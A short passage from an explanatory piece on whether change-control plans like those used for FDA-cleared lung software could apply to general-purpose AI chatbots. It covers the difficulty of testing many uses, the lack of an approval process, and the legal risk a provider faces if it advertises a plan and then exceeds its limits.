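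Such a plan would be harder to write for a general model than for the lung software, which has one intended use and a test set that specialists can largely agree on. People use a general model for many purposes, and the plan could protect only those its writers had thought to test. The provider also does not need the FDA's permission to release an ordinary chatbot, so a regulator would have no approval to attach a plan to.

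A provider could still publish a plan voluntarily. Customers would then know which changes to expect without notice. If the provider exceeded the plan's limits while still advertising them, it could face a deception claim under US law.
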